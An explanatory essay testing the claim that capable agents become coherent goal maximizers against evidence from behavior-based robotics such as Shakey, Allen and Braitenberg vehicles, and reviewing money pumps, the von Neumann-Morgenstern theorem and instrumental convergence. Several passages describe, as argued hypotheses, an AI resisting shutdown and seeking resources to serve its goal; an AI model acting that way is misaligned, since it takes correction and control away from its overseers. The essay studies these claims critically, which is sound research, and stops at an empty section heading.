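# How much real agents resemble coherent goal maximizers: the evidence from behavior-based robotics

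## The claim about coherent goals and the two ways of controlling a robot

Behavior-based robotics took shape in the mid-1980s. Its practitioners built robots that ran many simple reactions side by side, each linking a sensor reading to a movement, mostly without the explicit goals, world models and planning programs that earlier robots depended on. Roboticists argued for years about whether competent behavior needs those things. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety now have a similar dispute about a well-known argument that capable systems of any kind will end up acting as if they were maximizing one consistent goal. One way to check that argument is to look at what these robots did.

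### The claim

The claim has two parts. The first is that as systems become more capable, they come to act like maximizers of one consistent goal. The second is that a maximizer of almost any goal will seek resources and resist interference, because both help it achieve that goal.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He presented the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had just spoken about military robots and suggested that some listeners might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could be dangerous.

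The transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) argues that an intelligent system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A robot built to play chess can't play while it is off, so it will try to stop people from turning it off. It will try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with nearly everything, including chess. Once it can rewrite its own software, it will look for inconsistencies in its choices and remove them, because they waste resources. It will also state its goal explicitly as a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers), so that its future versions keep serving the same goal. On this view, the same is true however the system is built, because neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms are "all subject to the same kinds of pressures".

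The second half of the claim, usually called instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because other things matter too. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but doubts how much it predicts, since we can't always rank an agent's options by the power they bring without knowing its final goals. Tarsney thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining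 near-absolute power.

Thorstad also mentions, but sets aside, an assumption that matters more for robotics. Many of these arguments assume that AI systems are well described as having goals and optimizing them. The usual support for this comes from the coherence arguments, a family of theorems and thought experiments that connect coherent choices with maximizing a utility function. An agent's choices are coherent when no other strategy open to it does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, by the agent's own preferences. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, treats the coherence arguments as evidence of a pressure toward such behavior. The pressure might act through an agent that corrects itself, through makers who want it to succeed, or through competition with more consistent rivals. Grace does not know how strong the pressure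 is. She also allows that the arguments may not apply at all to a creature that has only tendencies to behave in certain ways and nothing like preferences, a description that fits quite a few robots.

### Shakey and sense-plan-act control

They have also made the opposite sort. Until the mid-1980s, the dominant way to control a mobile robot was a scheme called sense-plan-act. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a history written at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, divides it into three parts. A sensing system turns raw readings from cameras or sonar into a world model. A planner uses the model and a goal to generate a plan, and an executor carries out the plan. Nearly all the research went into modeling and planning, because executing a plan looked as easy as running a finished computer program.

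The best-known example is Shakey, which researchers at SRI in California developed from 1966 to 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects their reports. Shakey was a wheeled platform with a television camera, a range finder and wire "whiskers" that registered bumps, and it took its commands by radio from a separate computer. Its world model was a list of statements in formal logic about such things as which room each box was in, which rooms each door joined, and which doorways were clear. One set of experiments started with 170 of these statements.

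The planning program, STRIPS, had a description of each available action in the same logical terms: what must be true before the action, which statements it makes false, and which it makes true. To go through a door, the robot must be next to the door and in one of the two rooms that it joins, and nothing may be blocking it. Going through the door removes the statement that the robot is in the old room and adds a statement that it is in the new one. STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would end in a model where the goal statement was true.

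In one task, the experimenters typed an instruction to use box 2 to block a certain door. STRIPS found a plan of five steps: go to a door, go through it into a middle room, go to a second door, go through that into the room with the boxes, and push box 2 into place. The experimenters then put an extra box, which was not in the world model, in front of the second door. A vision routine found the path blocked, measured the obstacle, named it BOX3 and added it to the model. STRIPS had stored its plan with blanks for the specific rooms and doors, so the execution program, PLANEX, could fill them in differently and send Shakey through another room. This was still a planned experiment when the reports were written; the team later carried it out and filmed it.

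Shakey needed a carefully prepared environment for this. The team painted its boxes and wedges in uniform red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without detectable markings, and lit the rooms so evenly that there were almost no shadows. According to Gat, planning tends to go wrong elsewhere because it takes time, and the world may change before the plan is ready. A step may also turn out differently than the planner expected, and the robot then carries out the remaining steps in a situation they don't fit. Gat reports the nickname for the result, "running researcher syndrome", which refers to the person chasing the robot to reach its emergency stop button.

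Shakey is the standard example of a planning robot, though it also did some reacting and matches the textbook scheme only roughly. According to Gat, information in a sense-plan-act system flows one way, from sensors to model to plan to motors. But PLANEX checked the model again after every action, and it could go back to an earlier step or skip one that luck had made unnecessary. At the lowest level, a reflex normally kept Shakey from moving while a whisker was touching something. In *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, Nilsson later traced an interest in "reactive, yet purposive" systems back to the Shakey project.

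### Control without a plan

STRIPS is an example of deliberative control, which chooses actions by using a model of the world to predict and compare the results of alternatives. Reactive control chooses actions directly from current sensor readings, with little memory and no prediction. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (2019) takes both terms from a 1998 book by Arkin, the roboticist who spoke before Omohundro in Memphis.

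Behavior-based robots rely mainly on reactive control. Rodney Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, distinguished them from classical robots by how the engineer divides the system. In the classical design, each part handles one stage of the processing, and the robot does nothing until many parts work together. In the behavior-based design, each part is a behavior, a control process that runs from sensing to action for one activity, such as avoiding obstacles, and the engineer extends the robot by adding more behaviors. Brooks thought the world could serve as its own model because it is always up to date and complete, provided the robot senses it properly and often enough. Allen, the first robot from the mobile robot group he led at MIT, treated each sonar echo as a push away from the object that weakened with the square of the distance, and moved in the direction of the combined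 push. It would sit in the middle of a room until someone came near, then scurry away. Brooks arranged such behaviors in layers, a scheme called subsumption, and pointed out that parts that were not themselves goal-directed produced "seemingly goal-directed behavior".

### Three statements about goals

Much hangs on the word "seemingly". Someone who says that a robot has a goal may be making any of three statements:

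- A goal describes the behavior. This is an apparent goal, one that an observer can use whether or not anything inside the system stands for it.
- The behavior is robustly goal-directed: it keeps bringing about the same kind of outcome when circumstances change, by changing the means.
- The system contains a represented goal, a state that stands for an outcome and that the system uses to choose its actions, and it searches for ways to reach that outcome.

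A thermostat clearly has an apparent goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take the example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and give two descriptions of about equal length. One is a reaction, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", and the other is a goal, "keep the temperature close to the setting". The behavior fits both, and *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) adds that a system that can be read as an agent can usually be read as one in several ways. The thermostat does poorly on robustness because it has only one way to pursue its goal. If someone leaves a lamp beside the sensor, the lamp's heat keeps the heating off and the room goes cold. The thermostat represents a goal in a thin sense, since its setting stands for a temperature, but it only compares two numbers and has no process for finding another way to warm the room.

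An obstacle-avoiding robot like Allen does somewhat better. It moves away from a person on any side and from both moving and fixed objects, so its apparent goal of keeping clear survives many changes, but only as long as the sonar works. Gat notes that a smooth surface can reflect the sound away like a mirror, so that a purely reactive robot drives into a wall it detected a moment earlier. Allen's avoidance layer contains no statement that collisions are bad and doesn't search for ways to prevent them.

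Shakey, used as a route planner, satisfies all three statements within its few rooms. Its goal was a formula in the computer's memory that anyone could read. When BOX3 blocked the way, the route changed and the formula stayed the same. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes something close to this as the hallmark of goal-directed behavior, namely that goals combine flexibly with new knowledge about the world and with each other, as when a runner sets out to finish the Boston Marathon without getting injured.

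Ordinary success cannot show which statement is true. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah imagines two programs that play perfect tic-tac-toe. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks it up in a table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program then still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone. Shah does not conclude that search is what makes a program goal-directed. A program could search for actions whose names begin with the letter A, which hardly counts as pursuing anything, and many people are goal-directed although, in Shah's view, no goal is "baked into the brain". *The syntax and semantics of goals* treats a person's goal as a mental state that guides behavior, so the two accounts seem to disagree on that last point.

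These differences matter in practice for Omohundro's argument, because the argument doesn't apply to a system merely because it appears to have a goal. Allen would have fled from a person coming to switch it off, and an observer might have called that self-preservation. But its control program ran on a separate computer, and Allen would not have reacted to a person approaching that computer. To resist shutdown in general, a system needs some understanding of what shutdown leads to. Omohundro largely accepts this. He says that a first system's goals may be implicit in an algorithm, and that the pressure to make them explicit begins once the system can model the effects of its actions.

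### What robots can test

Robots are useful here partly because people can inspect how they work. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, since any measure reflects how well some formal model fits the system. One difficulty they raise is deciding whether a tennis player's goal is to win the match or to win it within a certain time. This is a serious problem for an observer who has only the behavior, or who faces billions of uninterpreted numbers in a neural network. It is much less serious for Shakey or Allen, because their builders published how the robots worked.

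These robots were also real agents, acting in real time on noisy sensor readings, which tends to expose a bad design. Brooks argued that a physical robot must get all its knowledge from its sensors and express all its goals as physical action, so every shortcut by the designer makes it less competent. Roboticists have also kept a fairly frank account of their failures over several decades. Gat writes that there is no record of Herbert, a celebrated MIT robot that collected soda cans, ever completing its whole task flawlessly.

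The claim concerns sufficiently powerful systems, and the early robots were weak. Omohundro's version also relies on systems being able to redesign themselves, which none of these robots could do. A clumsy robot with no consistent goal is therefore not a counterexample. The record can show only whether robots needed stored goals and planning as their builders asked more of them, and whether their choices became more consistent once they had both.

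The other limit is that people designed these robots by hand. An engineer who leaves out the planner has decided that the robot will not plan. Nobody makes that decision for a trained network. Training adjusts the network until its results are good, and the resulting policy, the rule for what to do in each situation, may be a large set of reactions, a planner, or some mixture that no engineer would have thought of.

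## What the coherence arguments prove and what they leave open

If the coherence arguments apply at all, they apply to reactive systems, planners and mixtures of the two, because their premises concern only an agent's choices, not how it makes them. The simplest of the arguments describes a swindle called the money pump.

### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one unit of money for each swap to something it prefers. The agent starts with A and 10 units. A trader offers C in exchange for A and one unit. The agent accepts and now has C and 9 units. It then pays another unit to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again, but only 7 units. By its own preferences, it would have done better to refuse every offer, and the trader can start another round.

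*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes an academic choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic will give up $500 for one step up in rank but not $1,000 for two, so the preferences are circular. A dean who takes a $20 bribe for each change of contract can collect $60 and leave the academic with the original offer.

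This version works only against an agent that considers one offer at a time. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can reason backward from the last. It knows that once it held B it would pay to get A back, so accepting the second offer would leave it with A and 7 units. It would rather have C and 9 units, so it accepts the first offer and refuses the second. It has then paid one unit for something it prefers to A.

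Gustafsson describes another money pump that works on agents with foresight. The agent starts with A. The trader first offers to take one unit, leave the agent with A and go away. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. The agent would accept the last offer, so at the second it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer it is therefore choosing between B and A minus one unit, and it pays. It could keep A for free by refusing all three offers, but it foresees that it would not refuse both later ones.

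### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Circular preferences are only one way to be inconsistent. The general result is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both hold, it is indifferent.
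- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a chance p of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance p of Y, and otherwise Z. This holds for every Z and every p above 0 and below 1.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

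An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility. To get the expected utility of a lottery, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results: p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

A delivery robot might prefer delivering its parcel to returning to its charger with the parcel, and prefer returning to running out of power in a corridor. We can assign delivery a utility of 1 and a dead battery a utility of 0. If the robot is indifferent between returning now and a gamble with a 60% chance of delivery and a 40% chance of a dead battery, then returning has a utility of 0.6. The robot should therefore attempt the delivery when its chance of success is 70% and return when it is 50%.

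The theorem puts no limit on what the agent may want. A robot that liked the dead battery best could satisfy all four axioms too. The theorem also doesn't involve traders or losses. Money pumps are a separate argument that a sensible agent would obey the axioms. Gustafsson thinks there are compelling pumps for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but found only something close to one for Continuity. An agent that violates Continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1%, or any smaller amount. That seems odd, but the agent gets a lower risk for each penny, so it has no guaranteed loss.

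### Any behavior maximizes something

The axioms leave open what counts as an outcome. Rohin Shah used this freedom in 2018 to argue that coherence does not entail goal-directed behavior. If an outcome is an entire history, meaning everything the agent observed and did, then for any policy we can define a utility function U that is 1 if the agent always takes the action the policy gives for the history so far, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy scores 1, the maximum, in any environment, so the policy maximizes expected utility.

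(U has to cover the whole history. If the agent instead earned a point for each correct step, it might break its policy once to avoid being switched off, and collect more points afterward.)

Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. Suppose its program sends three commands to a motor, left, right, left, regardless of what happens around it. U gives 1 to left-right-left and 0 to the other seven possible sequences, so the robot maximizes U perfectly. If someone switches it off after the second twitch, it has still followed its policy and its utility is still 1, so it has nothing to gain by resisting. A robot that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would have a reason to protect its battery, but this robot doesn't want twitches in that sense. Whoever writes down U has to copy the robot's program into it, so they learn nothing about the robot.

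The same trick gets rid of money pumps. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent may have wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Similarly, people who pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home have not been exploited. Gustafsson rules out this explanation by treating two outcomes as the same when rationality requires indifference between them. This rule is reasonable, but it adds an assumption about what it is rational to care about.

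U could instead be restricted to final outcomes, such as where the robot is and how much charge it has left. The twitching robot ends up where it started with less charge, although it could have sat still or driven to a charger. Twitching is then optimal only if U ranks low charge in that spot at least as high as every other outcome within reach. But a robot with that U should also switch on a heater that drains the battery faster and avoid anyone who tries to plug it in, and this robot does neither. Given enough different settings, the only utility function over final outcomes that still fits its behavior is total indifference, which yields no predictions. If we also know that the robot prefers more charge to less, twitching is suboptimal.

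Limiting U to final outcomes is therefore a strong assumption, and nobody has to accept it. People care about how things happen as well as how they end, and an AI system might too. But training can push the other way, because a process that scores only results will give a lower score to a strategy that goes in circles, even if preferences over histories could justify it.

A milder restriction is that U must be simple. Ronny Fernandez proposed something like this in a reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019). Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it treats it as an expected utility maximizer. The twitching robot does not meet this condition, because a program that just prints "twitch" repeatedly is shorter than one that models the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement,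 and picks the one that U ranks highest, and it predicts the robot just as well. A chess program, by contrast, is usually easier to predict by asking what move would help it win than by tracing its code by hand. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also mentions the trivial fit to histories as a difficulty for utility models.

Fernandez also has a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if you can best predict it by treating it as a maximizer. Shah answered that this is too broad, because many people's best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. The shortest-program version avoids that problem, but it is hard to apply to a machine that nobody has built yet. To find the shortest program, we would need to know a good deal about how the machine behaves, which is what we wanted to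 predict.

### Is there still a pressure toward coherence?

Katja Grace accepts that any behavior could be coherent but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, while the practical question is which behavior becomes more likely. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it.

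Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that includes morning classes they can't attend. An outside observer could say that the program preferred exactly this sequence of purchases. But suppose it really has preferences for gym access, a better membership and saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison. Then it is losing money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

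Grace also guesses how an agent's preferences would change as it became more coherent. A creature that can't decide whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will probably settle on something like twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting to ride dolphins or make one intricate sequence of trades. Becoming coherent should therefore leave an agent wanting roughly what it wanted before, but pursuing it more forcefully because it wastes less. Grace compares the incoherent agent to a company that rotates through three chief executives, each of whom cancels the last one's projects.

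*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), a summary by Grace, gives conditions under which inconsistent preferences would push an agent to correct itself. The agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency, and the likely loss has to be large enough to be worth correcting. It also has to treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing money must be good because each trade was good. And it needs a way to alter its own preferences. Humans meet these conditions at least partly, yet they still violate the axioms after hundreds of thousands of years.

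Grace's example of this is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair of options differs from the first only in that an 89% chance of a million has been replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in both options, so the switch in preference violates Independence.

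A robot of the kind Brooks built meets none of these conditions, though its engineer may meet all of them. An engineer who watches a robot switch back and forth between two tasks until its battery runs out has good reason to change the design. For early robots, then, the pressure Grace describes has to act through the engineers, whose own preferences are fairly clear.

Richard Ngo, in a reply to Grace, objected that a better argument about probabilities would not fill the main gap, which is the lack of an account of what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer. Grace appeals to internal preferences but, when pressed to define them, describes a tendency to favor certain outcomes across many circumstances, which is still a description of behavior. Ngo compares utility to the health points of characters in computer games. One could prove theorems about health points, and they might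 help a doctor decide whom to treat first. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make no progress, because the concept has no meaning at the level of cells and tissues.

This objection has a lot of force for neural networks but less for robots whose designs we can read, because in those robots we can look for the parts that favor one outcome over another. It also raises a point that Grace and Shah found they agreed on. The pressure, if it exists, acts on agents that already have goals in some weak sense and makes them pursue those goals more consistently. It doesn't justify inferring that a system has goals from the fact that it is intelligent. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments for that inference, but they rely on facts about what people want to build and how they train it.

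### Whether an agent must have complete preferences

Shah's construction suggests that it is too easy to count as an expected utility maximizer. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) argues that nobody has shown that an agent must be one to avoid dominated strategies. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems as proof that any agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none of them proves this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Dutch book arguments, which are about people who accept a set of bets that must lose overall, restrict only degrees of belief. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro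 left out the completeness assumption.

An agent can violate completeness even though it always has to choose something. It might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album either because it is indifferent or because its preferences are incomplete. Adding a dollar to the egg distinguishes the two cases. An indifferent agent will then prefer the egg with the dollar. If the agent still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

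Gaps also expose an agent to a money pump. Suppose an agent holds A and has gaps between A and B and between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with less than it had, though its preferences never require either swap. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes strictly less than one it turned down earlier. An agent following this rule will refuse A− after giving up A. If its strict preferences are transitive, and it knows the coming offers and can reason backward, it can follow the rule without acting against a preference.

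Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem of the supposedly missing kind. Suppose an agent names the price it would pay to move from any situation to any other, with a negative price meaning that it demands payment. If a trader can't profit from any round trip, the agent's preferences can't go in a circle. An agent that pays 2 units to go from the first situation to the second, and 3 to go from the second to the third, must demand at least 5 to return to the first. Thornley granted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than requiring expected utility maximization. The theorem also assumes completeness without stating it, because the agent has to name a price for every pair. Eventually the two agreed on nearly all the facts but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or merely left an assumption unstated.

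Another objection was that the rule gradually completes the agent's preferences, since each refusal puts more options off limits. Bales also suspects that the money pump for Completeness succeeds if the aim is to predict behavior, but doesn't argue the point in detail. To follow Thornley's rule, an agent must remember what it turned down, which a purely reactive robot can't do.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that incomplete preferences are desirable and criticizes the usual way of collecting human preferences for training for ruling them out. Raters have to say which of two answers is better and can't reply that the two are incomparable. If a trained model seems to have a complete ranking, some of that completeness may come from how the preferences were collected.

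### Would capable systems avoid exploitation?

Granting the axioms doesn't show that capable systems will obey them. A common argument that they will, which Tarsney credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that optimization penalizes sure losses and so eliminates agents that are vulnerable to them. Bales takes this argument seriously but rejects its strongest form.

One of Bales's examples is a company board. Bob ranks three plans X, Y, Z; Carol ranks them Y, Z, X; and Alice ranks them Z, X, Y. By majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, though no member has circular preferences. Firms face harsh competition and still let their boards vote, presumably because the exploitation rarely happens or because voting has other benefits. (A robot whose behaviors vote on its next movement could get into the same position.)

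Bales then weighs the benefits of consistency against the effort it takes. An inconsistency does harm only when someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade, or when events happen to have the same effect. Perfect consistency is also poor protection against swindlers, who can simply lie. The effort spent removing every preference cycle could instead go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market better.

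Real agents also have limited computing power. *Math for AI safety* (2026) counts the classical picture's need for unlimited computing power as a serious drawback. A robot with 20 deliveries to make could do them in more than two billion billion different orders, and uncertainty would add more possibilities to consider. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a 2022 result by Camara that for a large class of utility functions, agents cannot feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms, and have to approximate. Bales doesn't think this settles the matter, because a system might approximate a maximizer well enough for the model to be useful, perhaps mainly in the situations it meets most often.

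The arguments still support a weaker claim, that optimization pushes systems some way toward behaving like unexploitable agents, especially where exploitation is likely. To predict anything from this, we also need to know what sort of utility function the system has. Bales suggests that we might work this out by studying current training methods, or by arguing that the function will be simple. Bales adds that once we know the system's goals, they may tell us more than the fact that it maximizes expected utility.

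*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects even the simple utility function. It argues that one rigid goal can't govern all the decisions of a system flexible enough for a complex environment, and that having several values helps keep an intelligent agent adaptable. This is partly a claim about which designs work, so the history of robotics is relevant to it.

### Three predictions

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis and argues that critics of the thesis have changed what evidence it needs. Both points also apply to coherence. The arguments above suggest three things to look for.

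If Grace is right about the pressure toward coherence and it is strong, more capable systems should waste less through conflicting choices. A robot wastes battery charge and time this way when it undoes its own work or switches between tasks without finishing either. Mistakes such as misjudging a doorway don't count, because a robot with consistent preferences can still make them. For language models, *Utility Engineering* (2025) defines coherence as completeness plus transitivity, which can be tested by having the model compare many pairs of options. A test that always makes the model pick one option can find cycles, but it will miss Thornley's preferential gaps unless the tester also improves one option slightly and asks again.

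If a system is goal-directed in Fernandez's sense, one simple goal inferred from its behavior in some situations should predict what it does in others where its old methods no longer work. For example, if a robot seems to have the goal of keeping its battery full, an observer could unplug its usual charger, put a working one in the next room, and see whether the robot looks for the new charger or keeps returning to the old one. The observer has to fix the goal before the test, because a goal adjusted after each surprise could fit any behavior, as Shah's U does.

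The last prediction concerns design. Grace's argument relies on conflict inside the system, and an obvious way to settle such conflicts is a central mechanism that compares all the goals on one scale. The idea that competence leads toward explicit goals would gain support if engineers kept having to add such a mechanism as they gave robots more to do, and lose support if capable robots got by with local rules. The choices of robots with only local rules might still be coherent, because a fixed order of priority can be transitive without any part of the robot comparing goals.

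## How behavior-based robots act without a stored goal

A machine that follows a few fixed rules can move as if it had a destination. In *Vehicles*, a 1984 book of thought experiments, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a simple example with two light sensors, two wheels and no memory.

### A vehicle with two sensors

Each wheel has its own motor, and each sensor controls the speed of one wheel. Call the brightness at the left sensor a and at the right sensor b. In one design, each sensor slows the wheel on its own side:

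left wheel speed L = c − k·a

right wheel speed R = c − k·b

Here c is the speed of a wheel in darkness, and k measures how strongly light slows it. The vehicle moves forward at the average of the two speeds, c − k(a + b)/2. If the wheels are a distance w apart, it turns left at the rate (R − L)/w, which equals k(a − b)/w.

When a lamp is ahead and to the left, a is larger than b, so the right wheel runs faster and the vehicle turns toward the lamp. With c = 10 cm per second, k = 1, w = 10 cm and readings of 6 and 4, the wheels run at 4 and 6 cm per second and the vehicle turns about 11 degrees each second. It slows as the light gets stronger, and stops when both readings reach 10. If someone moves the lamp, the vehicle turns and follows it. Neither equation has a term for the lamp or for a distance from it, though an observer could reasonably say the vehicle is trying to park at a certain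 distance from the lamp.

*Biologically Inspired Navigation Primitives* sorts these vehicles by whether the wires are direct or crossed and whether more light speeds up a wheel or slows it down. The four combinations behave quite differently near a lamp:

| Wiring | L | R | Behavior near a lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, light speeds up the wheel | k·a | k·b | Turns away |
| Crossed, light speeds up the wheel | k·b | k·a | Turns toward it, accelerates and hits it |
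| Direct, light slows the wheel | c − k·a | c − k·b | Turns toward it and stops nearby |
| Crossed, light slows the wheel | c − k·b | c − k·a | Slows down, then turns away and leaves |

Braitenberg gave the vehicles psychological names. According to the textbook chapter *Braitenberg Vehicles*, the first shows "fear" and the second "aggression". The only difference between them is that two wires are crossed in the second.

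The surroundings can make the behavior look even cleverer. Suppose a box stands between the lamp and the vehicle that parks. If the left sensor enters the box's shadow, its reading drops, the left wheel speeds up, and the vehicle turns right, back into the light. The vehicle can get around the box this way, although it has no rule about boxes. But if both sensors enter the shadow together, both wheels run at full speed and the vehicle drives straight into the box.

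In 1969, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, argued that an ant's path along a beach is complicated mostly because the beach is. He suspected that the same might be true of people. Brooks notes in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) that within two pages Simon had narrowed the study of human behavior to puzzles in which letters stand for digits. A complicated path is weak evidence of a complicated controller, but it doesn't show that the ant has no goal, since an ant heading home would also take a winding path.

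### How subsumption joins simple controllers

Subsumption, the scheme Brooks used for the robot Allen, connects many small controllers of this general sort. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Brooks built each layer from finite state machines. A finite state machine is always in one of a limited number of named states, and it moves to another when a message arrives or a timer runs out. None of Brooks's machines needed more than sixteen states.

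A module could store a few values, but the modules had no shared memory. One module could affect another only by sending a message along a fixed wire. Each input held only the latest message, and the receiver never confirmed that it had read one, so messages often got lost.

To add a layer, the engineer connects new wires to the existing modules. A wire connected to a module's input can suppress the usual messages, so for a set time the module receives the new layer's messages instead. A wire connected to a module's output can inhibit it, so for a set time anything the module sends is lost and not replaced. The old layer keeps running throughout and regains control when the time is up.

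At first, a single message could give a higher layer control for a long preset period. Brooks later cut the period to two clock ticks of about 0.04 seconds each, so the higher layer had to keep sending messages to keep control. If it failed, the layer below would take over again in about a tenth of a second.

The engineer decides in advance which message takes priority when two reach the same input, so nothing in this arrangement calculates which of two actions is better.

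### The three layers of Allen

The robot Allen had a ring of twelve sonars, which took readings every second. Its bottom layer computed a repulsive force that weakened with the square of distance, so an object half a meter away repelled the robot sixteen times as strongly as one two meters away. The robot moved only if the combined force was strong enough, and a separate reflex stopped it when something was directly in front.

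Brooks reports that with only this layer running, two people could herd Allen nearly anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives. It ran for several hours without a collision, although the people walking around it were careful to move slowly.

The second layer produced a random heading about every ten seconds and combined it with the push away from nearby objects. The third looked for distant places and steered the robot toward them. It was meant to find open corridors with stereo cameras, but that program wasn't ready, so Brooks used a sonar routine that usually picked the farthest point in the room.

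Here is how a trip past a box would go. The distances are invented, but the modules and messages are Brooks's.

1. Allen has been standing still for a few seconds. A module called Whenlook detects this, inhibits the random wandering, and resets a counter called Integrate, which adds up the robot's movements.
2. The sonar routine picks a place 6 meters straight ahead. A module called Pathplan receives this as an angle and a distance.
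3. Pathplan sends a heading to a module called Avoid. This message suppresses any heading from the wandering module.
4. Meanwhile the bottom layer has detected a box ahead and slightly to the right. Its Feelforce module adds up the pushes and sends the total, which points backward and to the left, to Avoid and to Runaway, the module that makes the robot flee.
5. Avoid adds the push to the heading and gets a direction 25 degrees to the left, which it sends to the Turn module. Runaway may send Turn a command too, but the message from Avoid suppresses it.
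6. Turn rotates the robot and passes the command to Forward, which drives it 2 meters. Turn ignores new commands until the movement ends. If someone steps in front of the robot, though, a module called Collide can still tell Forward to stop.
7. Sensors on the wheels report the actual movement to Integrate. The robot is now 1.8 meters ahead of its starting point and 0.8 meters to the left of the direct line. Pathplan compares this with the destination and sends a new heading, about 36 degrees to the right, with 4.3 meters to go.
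8. With the box out of the way, Avoid passes on the headings almost unchanged. When Integrate's total is close enough to the destination, Pathplan stops sending, and Allen goes back to wandering.

Pathplan has no information about the box, and the modules that deal with the box have none about the destination. The correction in step 7 works the same way whether a box or a passing person caused the detour. It doesn't work for errors that the wheel sensors miss, such as those caused by a slipping wheel. Brooks's simulator added errors of up to 5% to each turn and each forward movement, and the simulated robot didn't reach its destinations exactly.

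Faulty sonar readings sometimes led Allen to choose a destination behind a wall. It would drive up to the wall and stop where the attraction of the destination and the push from the wall nearly cancelled, because Avoid ignored any movement that would take less than a second. Whenlook would then detect that the robot was idle and start a search for a new destination, so Allen got moving again only by giving up the old one. Shakey, the planning robot, could keep its goal and look for a route through another room.

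Allen's top layer did store a modest kind of goal. The angle and distance in Pathplan represented a place, and the robot used them to choose its headings. Brooks called this layer non-reactive and said it selected a goal, but stressed that it was made of the same sort of machines as the rest of the robot. The two lower layers had no such state.

### What Brooks claimed about goals

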